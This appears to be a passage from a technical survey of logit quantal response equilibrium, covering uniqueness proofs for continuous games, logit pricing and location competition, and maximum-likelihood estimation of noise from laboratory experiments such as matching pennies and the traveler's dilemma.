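The uniqueness proof for minimum effort works because the slope of a player's expected payoff at x depends on the others' choices only through their probabilities of choosing less than x. In the product game, the slope is the partner's mean choice, which depends on the whole distribution.

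In their 2002 paper on behavioural anomalies, Anderson and colleagues study a broad class of such games, in which payoffs depend on whether a player's choice is higher or lower than another's, as in auctions, price competition and coordination games. They prove that these games have a unique, symmetric logit equilibrium under conditions on the slope of expected payoffs. The table shows this slope for two players, where F and f are the opponent's cumulative probability and density at x.

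| Game | Expected payoff of choosing x | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum effort | [average of the lower effort] − cx | 1 − F − c |
| Traveler's dilemma, with bonus and penalty R | [average of the lower claim] + R(1 − F) − RF | 1 − F − 2Rf |
| Price competition for one customer, no costs | x(1 − F) | 1 − F − xf |
| First-price auction for a prize worth V | (V − x)F | (V − x)f − F |

There is only one symmetric equilibrium if the slope never rises with x when F and f are held fixed. All four games meet this condition.

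To see why this condition is enough, suppose there are two symmetric equilibria, A and B, and compare their choices at each percentile. Both distributions start at the bottom of the range and end at the top, so if they differ, there is a stretch of percentiles over which A's choices are higher than B's, with equality at both ends. Choices increase faster from one percentile to the next where the density is lower, so A's density must be lower than B's where the stretch begins and higher where it ends. A's density must therefore rise above B's at some percentile in between. At that percentile, A and B have the same F and the same f, but A has the higher x. The slope of expected payoff does not increase with x when F and f are held fixed, so A's slope is no greater than B's. From one percentile to the next, the logit density changes at a rate of λ times this slope, so A's density cannot rise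 above B's, and the two equilibria must be the same.

A second condition, that the slope falls as F rises with x and f held fixed, rules out equilibria in which two players behave differently. The argument is the same as for minimum effort. If player 1 has more probability below x, player 2 faces the lower slope, so player 1's density cannot drop below player 2's, and player 2's cumulative probability cannot catch up.

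The first condition can easily fail. It fails in the two-player minimum-effort game if each unit of effort costs 1.5 up to an effort of 0.5 and only 0.1 beyond it, because the slope then rises with x at 0.5. At λ = 100 this game has an equilibrium near 0, because the first units of effort cost more than they can add to the payoff. It has another near 1, because a player who expects an effort close to 1 earns almost 0.2 by matching it and nothing by choosing 0.

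A unique logit equilibrium can still be far from a Nash equilibrium. In price competition, for example, the Nash price equals cost, so sellers can avoid losing money only if their mistakes are above that price. Each seller's mistakes make higher prices more attractive to the other.

### The Nash demand game

In the Nash demand game, the bargaining game of the previous section, every pair of claims that adds up to exactly the whole cake is a Nash equilibrium. Noise would presumably again reduce this continuum to a single equilibrium, but nobody has proved this for low noise.

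The difficulty is that a claim of x succeeds if the opponent claims at most 1 − x, so the slope of the expected payoff at x depends on the opponent's distribution at 1 − x. Replacing one player's claim with the offer it leaves the other fixes this, because a claim then succeeds whenever it is no higher than the offer. But the two players then have different roles, so arguments that compare two curves obeying the same equation no longer apply. *The Nash Demand Game Revisited* reports that this approach failed even when restricted to symmetric equilibria. It also questions whether the 2002 existence theorem covers the game, so it gives a separate existence proof.

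The paper does prove that the equilibrium is unique at high noise. If an empty claim has zero utility, there is one equilibrium when each player's μ is more than 3.84 times the utility of the whole cake. The proof shows that the logit response is a contraction, as in finite games. The paper calls the result weak because experiments suggest a μ of about a tenth of the payoff range.

A finer estimate gives a better guarantee. Suppose players care only about their share of a cake of size 1. If the opponent's cumulative distribution changes by at most ε at every point, the expected payoff of each claim changes by at most ε, and the difference between two claims' payoffs changes by at most 2ε. The probability that a player's claim lies below any given point then changes by at most λ/4 times 2ε, as it would in a choice between two actions. The response is therefore a contraction when λ is below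 2, so there is one equilibrium whenever μ is above 0.5.

Below that level the evidence is numerical. The paper computed equilibria at μ = 1, 0.1 and 0.05 and never found more than one. Differences in precision changed payoffs more than claims. When one player had μ = 0.05 and the other μ = 1, the average claims were 0.490 and 0.485, but the more precise player earned 0.240 on average and the other 0.153. These searches make a single equilibrium plausible but do not rule out others.

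### Zero-sum games on continuous sets

If the second player in the product game loses xy instead of gaining it, the game is a rescaled version of the continuous matching pennies in the previous section. The multiple equilibria disappear because a higher mean for the first player now lowers the second player's mean, which lowers the first player's mean.

The same holds for any two-player zero-sum game with a continuous payoff function and bounded strategy ranges. The relative-entropy identity that Ma uses for finite games carries over with integrals in place of sums. Its right side is still zero, so any two equilibria must have the same densities. The proof for networks whose payoffs sum to zero also extends under the same conditions.

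Machine learning researchers have also reached this result in work on training pairs of models against each other, where they add entropy to make the problem easier to solve. Cai, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of Min-Max Langevin Dynamics and Algorithm*, identify the solution as the quantal response equilibrium. An and Lu (2025), in *Convergence of two-timescale gradient descent ascent dynamics*, attribute its uniqueness to the shape of the objective, which one player minimises and the other maximises. Without entropy, the objective is linear in each player's distribution, so many distributions can be equally good. Entropy makes the objective strictly curved in each distribution, so each player has only one best response.

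When the range of actions is unbounded, the logit density may not exist, as in the Cournot game with no production cost. Cai and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each player's payoff curves downwards at no less than some minimum rate as the player's own action changes. Payoffs from extreme actions are then low enough for the density to have a finite integral, and there is exactly one equilibrium.

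Players may fail to reach an equilibrium even when it is unique. The gradual adjustment process of the previous section always settles down in potential games, but not in every zero-sum game. *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent–ascent and associated particle system* (Seo, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the process converges exponentially fast if it starts close enough to the equilibrium. The paper also discusses a counterexample by Jean-Christophe Mourrat and Loucas Pillaud-Vivien, a smooth zero-sum game in which the players' distributions oscillate forever around the unique equilibrium from some starting points.

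Changing the adjustment process can restore convergence. An and Lu study players who adjust at very different speeds, so that the faster one has nearly finished responding before the slower one moves much. In *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics*, Lu and Monmarché (2025) let players follow a discounted average of past payoff slopes instead of the current slope, and prove exponential convergence at a fixed noise level. These changes make sense for an algorithm but are harder to defend as a description of how people learn.

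### A continuum of types

A game can also be infinite because players have infinitely many possible types, even if each has only two actions. In a volunteer's dilemma, for example, two people each receive 1 if at least one of them volunteers, and volunteering costs x. Costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each player knows only their own. A player's type is their cost x, and a strategy is a function that gives the probability of volunteering for each type.

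When a player has a continuum of types, a strategy is a function of the type, and there is no obvious way to spread noise over all such functions. Friedman and Gonçalves (2023), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with a Continuum of Types*, instead treat each type as a separate player who makes one noisy choice between two actions. They consider games in which one action becomes steadily better relative to the other as the player's type rises, and in which each action is better for some type. They prove that a function from types to probabilities is an equilibrium for some regular noisy response if and only if it is continuous, it is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing in the type, and the type that chooses each action half the time is indifferent between them.

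In the volunteer's dilemma, let q be the average probability that the other person volunteers. For a person with cost x, volunteering has an expected advantage of 1 − q − x, so a person with cost 1 − q is indifferent. People with lower costs volunteer more than half the time, and people with higher costs less than half the time. This puts q between (1 − q)/2 and (1 − q) + q/2, so q is between 1/3 and 2/3. Without noise, people volunteer when their cost is below 1/2, and q is 1/2. If the noisy response is symmetric between the two actions, as logit is, q is 1/2 at every noise level.

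Unlike the uniqueness results above, this theorem describes all the equilibria that any regular noisy response could produce, without fixing the formula or the noise level, so it does not determine how many equilibria a logit model has at a given λ. It is mainly useful for testing. Friedman and Gonçalves apply it to an experiment by Juan Carrillo and Thomas Palfrey in which players of different strengths chose whether to fight or compromise. The type that chose each action half the time did strictly better with one of them, which no regular quantal response equilibrium allows.

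The number of equilibria depends on how much players' private costs differ. Suppose the costs in the two-action effort game are spread evenly over an interval of width w. If the partner's probability of high effort rises by a small amount, a logit player's average probability of high effort rises by less than 1/w times that amount, however high the precision λ is. The game therefore has only one equilibrium at every noise level if w is at least 1. If the interval lies strictly between 0 and 1, everyone choosing high effort and everyone choosing low effort are both Nash equilibria in which every type would lose by deviating, and the game has several logit equilibria once λ is high enough.

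## Competition for customers or voters who choose by logit

In every game so far the players themselves have been noisy, and more noise has tended to remove equilibria. In many models of markets and elections, firms or candidates instead best respond exactly, while the customers or voters they compete for choose by logit. The competitors can then reach a pure Nash equilibrium at a positive noise level, which logit players never do. Customer noise often creates such an equilibrium because demand no longer jumps when one firm becomes slightly better than another. But in some games a little customer noise removes a pure equilibrium that exists under exact choice, and only a larger amount restores one.

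### The logit markup

Suppose n firms sell similar products that cost c per unit to make, and every customer buys one unit from one of them. If firm i charges p_i, a customer buys from it with probability

s_i = exp(−p_i/μ) / [sum of exp(−p_j/μ) over all firms j].

As with noisy players, μ may measure differences in private tastes instead of mistakes.

Firm i earns (p_i − c)s_i per customer in the market. If it raises its price slightly, it earns more from the customers who stay but loses others at a rate of s_i(1 − s_i)/μ, each worth p_i − c. The two effects balance when

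p_i − c = μ/(1 − s_i).

This is the firm's best price against any prices of its rivals. As p_i rises, both p_i − c and 1 − s_i rise, so profit stops rising and starts falling only once. If two firms charged different prices, the formula would give the dearer firm the larger share, but logit customers buy less often from the dearer firm. All firms must therefore charge the same price, each share is 1/n, and

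price − cost = μn/(n − 1).

| Firms | Price minus cost | Profit of each firm, per customer in the market |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2μ | μ |
| 3 | 1.5μ | 0.5μ |
| 10 | 1.11μ | 0.11μ |
| Very many | μ | 0 |

With two firms, no costs and μ = 1, each firm charges 2 and earns 1. If one firm cuts its price to 1, it sells to 73 per cent of customers but earns 0.73. If it instead raises its price to 3, it earns 0.81.

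As μ goes to zero, the price falls to cost, as it does when customers always buy from the cheapest firm. Adding competitors always lowers the price when customers choose by logit, whereas noisy sellers may charge more on average when rivals join. But the markup never falls below μ, because each firm keeps some customers who like its product best.

The formula assumes that customers must buy from someone, so if all the firms raise their prices together, they lose no customers, and a single firm could charge any price. An outside option, such as buying nothing, limits prices further. Suppose that in the two-firm example a product is worth 2 minus its price and buying nothing is worth 0, before the random terms are added. The equilibrium price falls from 2 to 1.60.

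To ensure that a price equilibrium exists, economists often assume that customers differ enough to smooth demand. *Two is enough* (2023) traces this assumption to Harold Hotelling and cites Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff's general theorem of 1991. Under that theorem, a pure price equilibrium exists if the distribution of customers' characteristics satisfies a weak form of concavity on a convex set, so logit is one convenient case among many.

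### Firms with several products

A firm that sells several products has to consider that a customer who leaves one of them may buy another. Under logit, customers who leave a product spread over the alternatives in proportion to their shares. The best price for each product j then satisfies

p_j − c_j = μ + [the firm's profit per customer in the market].

The right side is the same for all the firm's products, so the firm adds the same markup, μ/(1 − S), to each product's unit cost, where S is the firm's total share.

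Sándor (2004), in *On Price Equilibrium with Multi-Product Firms*, proves that exactly one price equilibrium exists when unit costs are constant, customers have an outside option, and their payoff falls linearly with price. The products may differ in cost and quality in any way.

The uniqueness part has a short argument. Let H be the sum at the bottom of the logit formula, including a 1 for the outside option. Let A be the sum of exp((quality − cost)/μ) over one firm's products. Putting the markup into the logit formula gives

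S × exp(1/(1 − S)) = A/H.

The left side rises with S, so H determines each firm's share, and a higher H lowers every share. The firms' shares and the share of customers who buy nothing, 1/H, must add up to 1, and they do so at only one value of H.

Showing that prices satisfying these conditions are best responses is harder. The usual theorems require that, if two price lists each earn at least a given profit, any average of them does too, and a multi-product firm's logit profit can violate this. Sándor instead uses Kellogg's fixed-point theorem to show that each firm has only one candidate for its best price list, and then shows that a best list exists.

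Morrow and Skerlos (2010), in *On the Existence of Bertrand-Nash Equilibrium Prices Under Logit Demand*, extend the existence result to customers whose payoff is not linear in price and to unit costs that rise with output. They also consider customers with limited budgets, where a firm may do best by pricing some of its products out of the market.

They are sceptical about the resulting prices. If customers become more sensitive to price as prices rise, a firm must set a lower markup on the products that customers value more, provided these also cost more to make. If sensitivity is constant, the firm adds the same amount to every unit cost, and adding €125 is a markup of 125 per cent on a product that costs €100 but 12.5 per cent on one that costs €1,000. Firms that add a fixed percentage to cost are therefore not playing an equilibrium of this model. Two firms that make an identical product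 at the same unit cost may also charge different prices for it, because the firm with the more profitable range sets higher markups.

The equal markups follow from the way logit customers switch. When the price of a luxury car rises, its buyers in the model switch to small cars and other luxury cars in proportion to sales, although real buyers mostly turn to similar cars. Morrow and Skerlos conclude that price equilibrium cannot adequately describe how such firms set prices, but the unrealistic markups are at least as much a reason to doubt simple logit demand. They name the lack of further differences between customers as their most limiting assumption.

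### Clustering at the centre

Hotelling's 1929 model places customers evenly along a line, and each goes to the nearest seller. If two sellers charge the same fixed price and choose only their locations, both choose the centre. *Hotelling-Downs Model with Limited Attraction* (2016) recounts the result that three sellers have no pure equilibrium. If all three are at the same point, each gets a third of the customers, and one of them can get almost half or more by moving slightly to one side. Otherwise, at least one of the outermost sellers is alone and gains by moving towards the others. Four sellers have a pure equilibrium, with two a quarter of the way along the line and two three quarters of the way along.

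Now let customers choose by logit. The line has length 1, travel costs t per unit of distance, and a customer at x chooses a seller at y with probability proportional to exp(−t|x − y|/μ). All n sellers stand at the centre, and one of them moves a small distance d to the left. Customers on the left now find this seller better by td, and those on the right find it worse by td. These effects almost cancel, and two smaller ones decide the matter:

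- The customers between the seller's new position and the centre no longer gain the full td, which costs the seller a share proportional to td²/μ.
- Below a probability of one half, the logit curve bends upwards, so the seller gains more from the customers who like the move than it loses from the others. This adds a share proportional to ½(1 − 2/n)(td/μ)².

The constant of proportionality is the same in both, so the move does not pay if

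μ ≥ t(1/2 − 1/n).

The threshold is zero with two sellers and t/6 with three, and it approaches t/2 as the number of sellers grows. The table shows what happens when one of three sellers moves 0.1 away from the centre, with t = 1.

| Customer noise μ | Share if the seller stays | Share if it moves by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nearest seller) | 0.333 | 0.450 |
| 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.343 |
| 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.331 |

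When the noise is above t/6, a seller does not gain from larger moves either, so three sellers have a pure equilibrium, which they lack when customers always go to the nearest seller. Below t/6, clustering at the center is no longer an equilibrium, but the calculation does not rule out an equilibrium in which the sellers locate apart.

If sellers also choose their prices, there is another problem for customer noise to fix, because without noise no price equilibrium exists when two sellers are too close together. D'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979) showed this in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, and so showed that Hotelling was wrong to conclude that the sellers would meet at the centre. Suppose that the sellers are placed symmetrically, a distance D apart, and have no costs. In the only possible price equilibrium, both charge t and earn t/2. But a seller who undercuts the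 other by slightly more than tD takes the whole market and earns almost t(1 − D), which is more than t/2 whenever D is less than half the line.

De Palma, Thisse and colleagues (1985) restored Hotelling's conclusion in *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Holds under Sufficient Heterogeneity*. They showed that n firms locate at the centre and charge more than cost if customers' tastes differ enough.

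When two firms choose price and location at the same time in the logit model on the unit line, both locating at the centre is an equilibrium only if μ is at least about 0.08t. A test that considers only small moves gives a threshold of zero for two firms. At μ = 0.05 and t = 1, two firms at the centre each charge 0.10 and earn 0.05. A firm that moves to 0.25 and raises its price to 0.25 keeps only 27 per cent of customers but earns 0.068. At μ = 0.1, no such move raises profit.

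Sellers may locate differently if customers choose randomly in another way. In Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2017), *Shapley Facility Location Games*, each customer draws a random standard and picks with equal probability among the sellers who meet it, or buys nothing if none does. A seller is less likely to meet the standard of a customer who is farther away. In equilibrium, two sellers on the unit line locate at 3/8 and 5/8 instead of the centre. If both are at the centre, each sells to 37.5 per cent of customers. A seller that moves an eighth to the left sells to 39.3 per cent, partly because it reaches people who would have bought nothing.

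Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that this game has a pure equilibrium for any number of sellers and any distribution of customers. If k sellers meet a customer's standard, each makes the sale with probability 1/k. Let each such customer contribute 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k to a total over all customers and standards. When another seller meets a customer's standard, the total rises by exactly that seller's gain, so the total is a potential function and its maximum is a pure equilibrium.

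Logit does not share this property in general. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) studies publishers who compete for a softmax ranking and gives an example with three publishers in which no exact potential function exists at any positive precision. An equilibrium therefore can't be proved to exist there using an exact potential function, but other methods may still work. In *Hotelling Games with Random Tolerance Intervals* (2019), customers consider only sellers within a random distance, and a pure equilibrium exists for any number of sellers. The sellers choose separate locations even though they don't compete on price.

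### Candidates and voters

Anthony Downs developed a political version of Hotelling's model in which candidates choose positions and each voter supports the nearest candidate. When two candidates compete on a single issue, both adopt the median voter's position. With more issues, the game usually has no pure equilibrium. For example, if three equal groups of voters sit at the corners of a triangle, a candidate can always find a position closer to two of the groups than the rival's.

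*Negative Representation and Instability in Democratic Elections* (2018) points out that an equilibrium often returns if voters choose with some randomness, because support then changes smoothly as candidates move. Suppose that a voter loses b times the squared distance to a candidate's position and votes by logit, and that candidates maximise their share of the vote. If all n candidates stand at the average voter's position, a small move from there does not pay when

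μ ≥ 2bσ²(1 − 2/n),

where σ² is the variance of voters' positions. With several issues, the variance is the one in the direction in which voters differ most. The reasoning is the same as for sellers on a line. A move of d costs the candidate a term proportional to bd²/μ, because it takes the candidate away from the average, and adds ½(1 − 2/n) × 4b²σ²d²/μ², because voters in one direction react more than voters in the other.

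Candidates may differ in general popularity. If a candidate gets a share ρ of the vote when all stand at the average, ρ replaces 1/n in the formula. A candidate with 10 per cent of the vote stays at the average only if μ is at least 1.6bσ², while 0.4bσ² is enough for a candidate with 40 per cent. The least popular candidate is therefore the first to leave the average as the noise falls.

Like the condition for sellers, this one ensures only that small moves don't benefit a candidate. In the triangle example with two candidates, sides of length 1 and b = 1, small moves from the average never help. But when μ is below about 0.08, a candidate gains by jumping to a point near the middle of one side, so voter noise restores the equilibrium only if μ is large enough.

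### When a little noise removes an equilibrium

Suppose that 60 per cent of customers want a product at position 0 and 40 per cent want one at position 1, and each customer's loss is the squared distance from their ideal to the product they buy. Two firms charge equal prices and each choose a position. If customers always buy the closer product, the only pure equilibrium has both firms at 0, since a firm that moves away gets at most 40 per cent of customers.

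With logit customers, this equilibrium disappears. At μ = 0.05, a firm that moves from 0 to 0.02 while its rival stays gets 57 per cent of all customers. The move raises the loss of customers who want 0 by only 0.0004, which hardly affects their choices, but it lowers the loss of those who want 1 by 0.04, which is nearly as large as μ. At any common position other than the average, 0.4, a firm can likewise win more than half the customers by taking a small step towards the average. Because the two firms split a fixed number of customers and the game is symmetric, any position a firm takes in a pure equilibrium must also be an equilibrium when both firms choose it. The only possible pure equilibrium therefore has both firms at the average.

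At low noise, it is not an equilibrium for both firms to choose the average position either. If μ = 0.05 and the rival is at the average, 0.4, a firm at 0 gets 58 per cent of customers, compared with 50 per cent if it also chose 0.4.

| Customer noise μ | Pure equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0 | Both firms at 0 |
| Between 0 and about 0.1 | None |
| Above about 0.1 | Both firms at 0.4 |

This is a small case of the game in *Heterogeneous Data Game* (Xu, Wang and Li, 2025), in which companies each train one machine-learning model for customers with different data, such as hospitals with different patients. With two companies and exact choice, both serve the largest customer group perfectly in any pure equilibrium. Under logit choice, any pure equilibrium instead has both offering the model with the lowest average loss over all customers.

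With more than two firms, Xu and colleagues find that only specialised equilibria are possible at low noise, and only the common equilibrium, with every firm at the average, at high noise. Both types can exist at noise levels in between. Once the common equilibrium appears, it persists at every higher noise level. In the example with 60 per cent of customers at 0 and 40 per cent at 1, three firms and exact choice lead to two firms at 0 and one at 1. An equilibrium close to this one remains when the noise is small, because customers at 1 already have a firm that suits them, so a firm at 0 attracts almost none of them by moving slightly towards 1. The common equilibrium at 0.4 appears at a noise of about 0.19, whereas checking only small moves would give a threshold of 0.16.

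The same loss of equilibrium occurs in the exposure games between content creators on online platforms in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022). Users and items are vectors, and an item's score with a user is their dot product. Every item has length 1, so creators choose only its direction. The platform shows items with softmax probabilities based on the scores, and each creator wants as many views as possible.

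With two creators and lists of two non-negative numbers, Hron and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium always exists if the platform shows only the top item, but may not exist under softmax. For example, if 60 per cent of users care about only one topic and 40 per cent about only the other, softmax gives no pure equilibrium at positive temperatures below about 0.1. Any pure equilibrium under softmax has both creators aim at the average user. With longer lists or negative entries, a pure equilibrium may not exist even under the top-item rule. A mixed equilibrium always exists.

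At high temperatures the content becomes uniform. For any tolerance, however small, there is a temperature above which no creator at the average can gain more than that by moving. This alone would mean little, because views hardly depend on content when the temperature is very high, but Hron and colleagues also show that the only positions from which a creator could gain anything move closer to the average as the temperature rises. They then simulated 10 or 100 creators competing for the 943 users of a film-rating dataset and the 13,698 users of a music dataset. Creators concentrated around the average user at a temperature of 1, while at lower temperatures only small groups of them converged. The simulations adjusted content in small steps, so they could find only positions from which no small change helps a creator. The result still goes against the intuition that showing items more randomly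 encourages more varied content.

*Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) covers markets that have no pure equilibrium under exact choice. Such a market still has none when customers choose by softmax at a low enough temperature, provided that at every combination of the competitors' choices, some competitor could gain at least a fixed positive amount by changing its own choice.

### A simulated laptop market

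In most markets, firms choose products and prices together, and customers differ in many ways. Dressler, Kurz and Steiner (2025), in *Computing Nash equilibria for product design*, simulated such a market using cost figures from a laptop maker. Two to five identical firms each offered one to four laptops to 500 customers. A laptop had a price and up to five other features, such as display size and battery life, each with five levels.

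The customers had different preferences and chose either by logit or deterministically, in which case they always took the laptop they valued most. Firms took turns choosing their most profitable products until no firm wanted to change its choice. Dressler and colleagues started this process from every possible combination of rival products, so they found every pure equilibrium.

Of the 1,536 runs, 12.4 per cent had no pure equilibrium. Most of these used deterministic choice, usually with one product per firm. Logit choice led to higher prices and profits, and to fewer equilibria in which firms offered different products. The markup formula and the clustering results predict these directions, although this market is too complicated for either derivation. The size of the price difference is less informative, because customers had to buy a laptop from one of the firms and prices could not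 exceed €1,499.

Dressler and colleagues also estimated the customers' preferences from simulated surveys and recomputed the equilibria, as a firm that doesn't know the true preferences would have to do. Under deterministic choice, the equilibrium frequency of each price level differed from its true value by at most 1.6 percentage points on average. Under logit choice, the average difference was between 3.7 and 18.3 points, depending on the method and the type of market. An error in the estimated noise parameter μ changes the markup directly, so a firm that uses logit to predict its competitors' prices needs a good estimate of μ.

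## Estimating the noise and testing the predictions

In a laboratory game the experimenter sets the payoffs, so the precision λ is the only unknown in the logit model. Researchers pick the λ that best fits the subjects' choices. A good fit alone is weak evidence for the model, because one free parameter can often match one average. A harder test is whether the same λ predicts behaviour when the payoffs change or in a different game.

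### Maximum likelihood

McKelvey and Palfrey's 1995 paper set the convention of estimating λ by maximum likelihood:

1. For a trial value of λ, compute the logit equilibrium.
2. For every choice a subject made, take the logarithm of the probability that this equilibrium gives it, and add up the logarithms. The total is the log-likelihood.
3. Repeat for other values of λ and keep the one with the highest total.

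Suppose subjects in the effort game with c = 0.6 make 100 choices, and 10 of them are high effort. At λ = 3 the equilibrium probability of high effort is 0.27, and the log-likelihood is −41.6. At λ = 6 the probability is 0.032 and the log-likelihood is −37.3. The log-likelihood is highest, at −32.5, when λ = 4.39, where the probability equals the observed share of 0.1. A standard test rejects a value of λ at the 5 per cent level if its log-likelihood is more than 1.92 below the maximum, so it rejects both 3 and 6.

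With two actions and a symmetric equilibrium, the logit equation can be solved for λ directly:

λ = log(p/(1 − p)) / (p − c),

where p is the observed frequency of high effort. With more actions, or with several treatments, usually no λ reproduces every frequency, and maximum likelihood gives the best compromise.

Bland and Turocy point out that software which follows a branch of equilibria already calculates how fast each probability changes along it, so finding the maximum of the likelihood takes almost no extra computation. The likelihood can have more than one peak on the same branch, as it does for some possible matching pennies data, so the search has to cover the whole branch.

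### Fitting the wrong equilibrium

When a game has several logit equilibria, the estimate of λ depends on which ones the researcher considers. Suppose 90 of the 100 choices in the effort game are high effort. On the principal branch, the probability of high effort never exceeds 0.5, so the best fit is λ = 0, with a log-likelihood of −69.3. A researcher who considered only this branch would conclude that the subjects were choosing at random. On the high-effort branch, λ = 7.32 fits the frequency exactly, with a log-likelihood of −32.5.

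Pooling groups that have settled in different equilibria causes a similar error. At λ = 10, the effort game has one equilibrium with 98 per cent high effort and another with 0.25 per cent. If half the groups are in each, the pooled frequency is 49 per cent, and the formula gives λ = 0.36. This estimate implies almost random choice, although every group is choosing precisely. To avoid this, researchers can fit each group separately, or use a likelihood that assigns each group to a branch, before testing whether the groups share one λ.

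At a pitchfork, where branches cross, the direction in which the software traces the curve changes sign. This happens in the battle of the sexes at λ = 0.535. Bland and Turocy report that home-made programs often fail to check for the sign change and get stuck at the crossing, which a user could mistake for the end of the branch.

### Matching pennies

Jack Ochs ran one of the first experiments to which McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the model. In his game, Row wants the two players' choices to match and Column wants them to differ. Row's payoff comes first in each payoff pair.

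| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Up | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up half the time and Column plays Left a fifth of the time. McKelvey and Palfrey divided the 52 rounds into four blocks and estimated λ for each. Bland and Turocy reproduced their estimates exactly.

| Rounds | Observed: Up, Left | Logit equilibrium: Up, Left | Estimated λ |
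|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527, 0.366 | 0.615, 0.383 | 1.86 |
| 17–32 | 0.573, 0.393 | 0.610, 0.405 | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 0.610, 0.302 | 0.614, 0.301 | 3.31 |
| 49–52 | 0.455, 0.285 | 0.500, 0.200 | Infinite |

In the first three blocks, Row plays Up more than half the time, as logit predicts and Nash equilibrium does not. The fit is nearly perfect in the third block and poor in the first. The infinite estimate at the end comes from only four rounds, so it is weak evidence that the subjects had learned to play the Nash equilibrium.

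The results also depend on how the payoffs are scaled. Before fitting, McKelvey and Palfrey multiplied Row's payoffs by about 0.28 and Column's by 1.11. Rescaling both players' payoffs by the same factor would only rescale λ, but using different factors changes the predictions. With the payoffs in the table above, Row plays Up 71 per cent of the time in the logit equilibrium at λ = 2.14. With the rescaled payoffs, Row never plays Up more than 62 per cent of the time at any λ, which is much closer to what the subjects did. Comparing estimates of λ across papers therefore requires knowing how each paper converted its payoffs, as well as the currency.

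Goeree, Holt and Palfrey ran the version in which Row earns 10 from one match and a second treatment in which Row earns 10/9 from it. No other payoff changed. In the Nash equilibria, Row plays Top half the time in both treatments, while Column plays Right 90 per cent of the time in the first and 10 per cent in the second. Goeree and colleagues fitted one λ to both treatments. With the payoff of 10, subjects playing Row chose Top far more than half the time, and those playing Column chose Right far less than 90 per cent of the time. The fitted equilibrium departs from Nash in the same direction as the subjects did in both roles, but it misses the exact frequencies. The original analysis of these games rejected logit with identically distributed shocks, as Haile and colleagues note, and fitted the data only after adding a risk-aversion parameter.

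### Estimating without solving for the equilibrium

Solving for an equilibrium at every trial λ can be slow in large games. In 2005 Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu proposed a shortcut. If players have correct beliefs, the frequencies in the data are good estimates of those beliefs. The researcher can therefore calculate once each action's expected payoff against the observed frequencies, treat those payoffs as fixed, and fit λ as if each player faced a decision with no opponent.

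If the observed frequencies are exactly a logit equilibrium, the shortcut and the full method give the same λ. In real data the estimates can differ completely. In Ochs's last four rounds, the shortcut gives λ = 0, which is purely random choice, while the full method gives an infinite λ. Against the observed frequencies, Up was slightly better for Row, who played it 45.5 per cent of the time, and Left was slightly better for Column, who played it 28.5 per cent of the time. Both players chose the worse action more often, so the shortcut's best fit is λ = 0. But near a mixed equilibrium all actions earn nearly the same, and a small change in the frequencies is enough to reverse which one is better.

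Bland and Turocy also tested the two methods on simulated data from a two-bidder first-price auction, where they knew the true λ. In one treatment each bidder's value for the prize was 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 11, and in the other it was 0, 3, 5, 7, 9 or 12. With a true λ of 16, the full method's median estimates were 16.1 in the first treatment and 16.2 in the second, while the shortcut's were 12.9 and 15.0. A researcher using the shortcut might conclude that bidders were noisier in the first treatment, though the true λ was the same in both. Bland and Turocy also added a fixed pleasure from winning, worth 1, which the shortcut tended to underestimate in the first treatment at high λ.

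They conclude that the shortcut is almost never justified for two-player games. Their program traces the equilibria of an auction with 50 possible values and 100 possible bids in about 20 minutes. The shortcut does have one advantage in games with several equilibria. It takes the opponents' observed behaviour as given, so the researcher doesn't need to know which branch a group is on. In the pooled example above, applying it to each group separately would return λ = 10 for both kinds of group.

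### Predicting one game from another

The most demanding tests estimate λ in one game and use it to predict behavior in another. In *Learning and Noisy Equilibrium Behavior in an Experimental Study*, Capra, Goeree and colleagues (2002) did this for price competition, using a λ they had estimated from a traveler's dilemma experiment published in 1999.

In the traveler's dilemma, both players receive the lower of their two claims, plus a bonus of R for the player who made it and minus a penalty of R for the other. The best response to any known claim above the minimum is to claim slightly less. *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* traces this undercutting down to the only Nash equilibrium, in which both players make the lowest possible claim. This equilibrium is the same for every bonus larger than the smallest step between claims. But when R is small,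 a player who claims too much loses little, and noisy players can push each other's claims up.

In the 1999 experiment, claims ranged from 80 to 200 cents, and subjects changed partners at random between rounds. The table shows average claims in the last five rounds and the logit predictions with a single noise level of 8.3 cents, or λ = 0.12 with payoffs measured in cents.

| Bonus and penalty R (cents) | Nash claim | Logit average | Observed average |
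|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 183 | 195 |
| 10 | 80 | 174 | 186 |
| 20 | 80 | 149 | 119 |
| 25 | 80 | 133 | 138 |
| 50 | 80 | 95 | 85 |
| 80 | 80 | 88 | 81 |

One parameter accounts for most of a change of more than a dollar in claims, where Nash equilibrium predicts no change. The largest error is at R = 20, where the observed average is 30 cents below the prediction and also below the observed average at R = 25. The observed claims are more extreme than the predictions at both ends of the table.

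People who play only once behave similarly. *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* reports an experiment with claims between 180 and 300. About 80 per cent of subjects claimed at least 290 when the bonus was small, and about 80 per cent claimed the minimum of 180 when it was large. Misunderstanding does not explain the high claims, since 38 of 45 game theorists in another study chose a claim between 90 and 100 when the bonus was small.

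In the price competition game, two firms with no costs each choose a price between 60 and 160. The cheaper firm sells 1 unit. The dearer firm must then match the lower price and sells only α units, where α is less than 1. If the rival's price has density f and cumulative distribution F, the expected payoff of a price x is

π(x) = x[1 − F(x)] + α × [integral of y f(y) from 60 to x].

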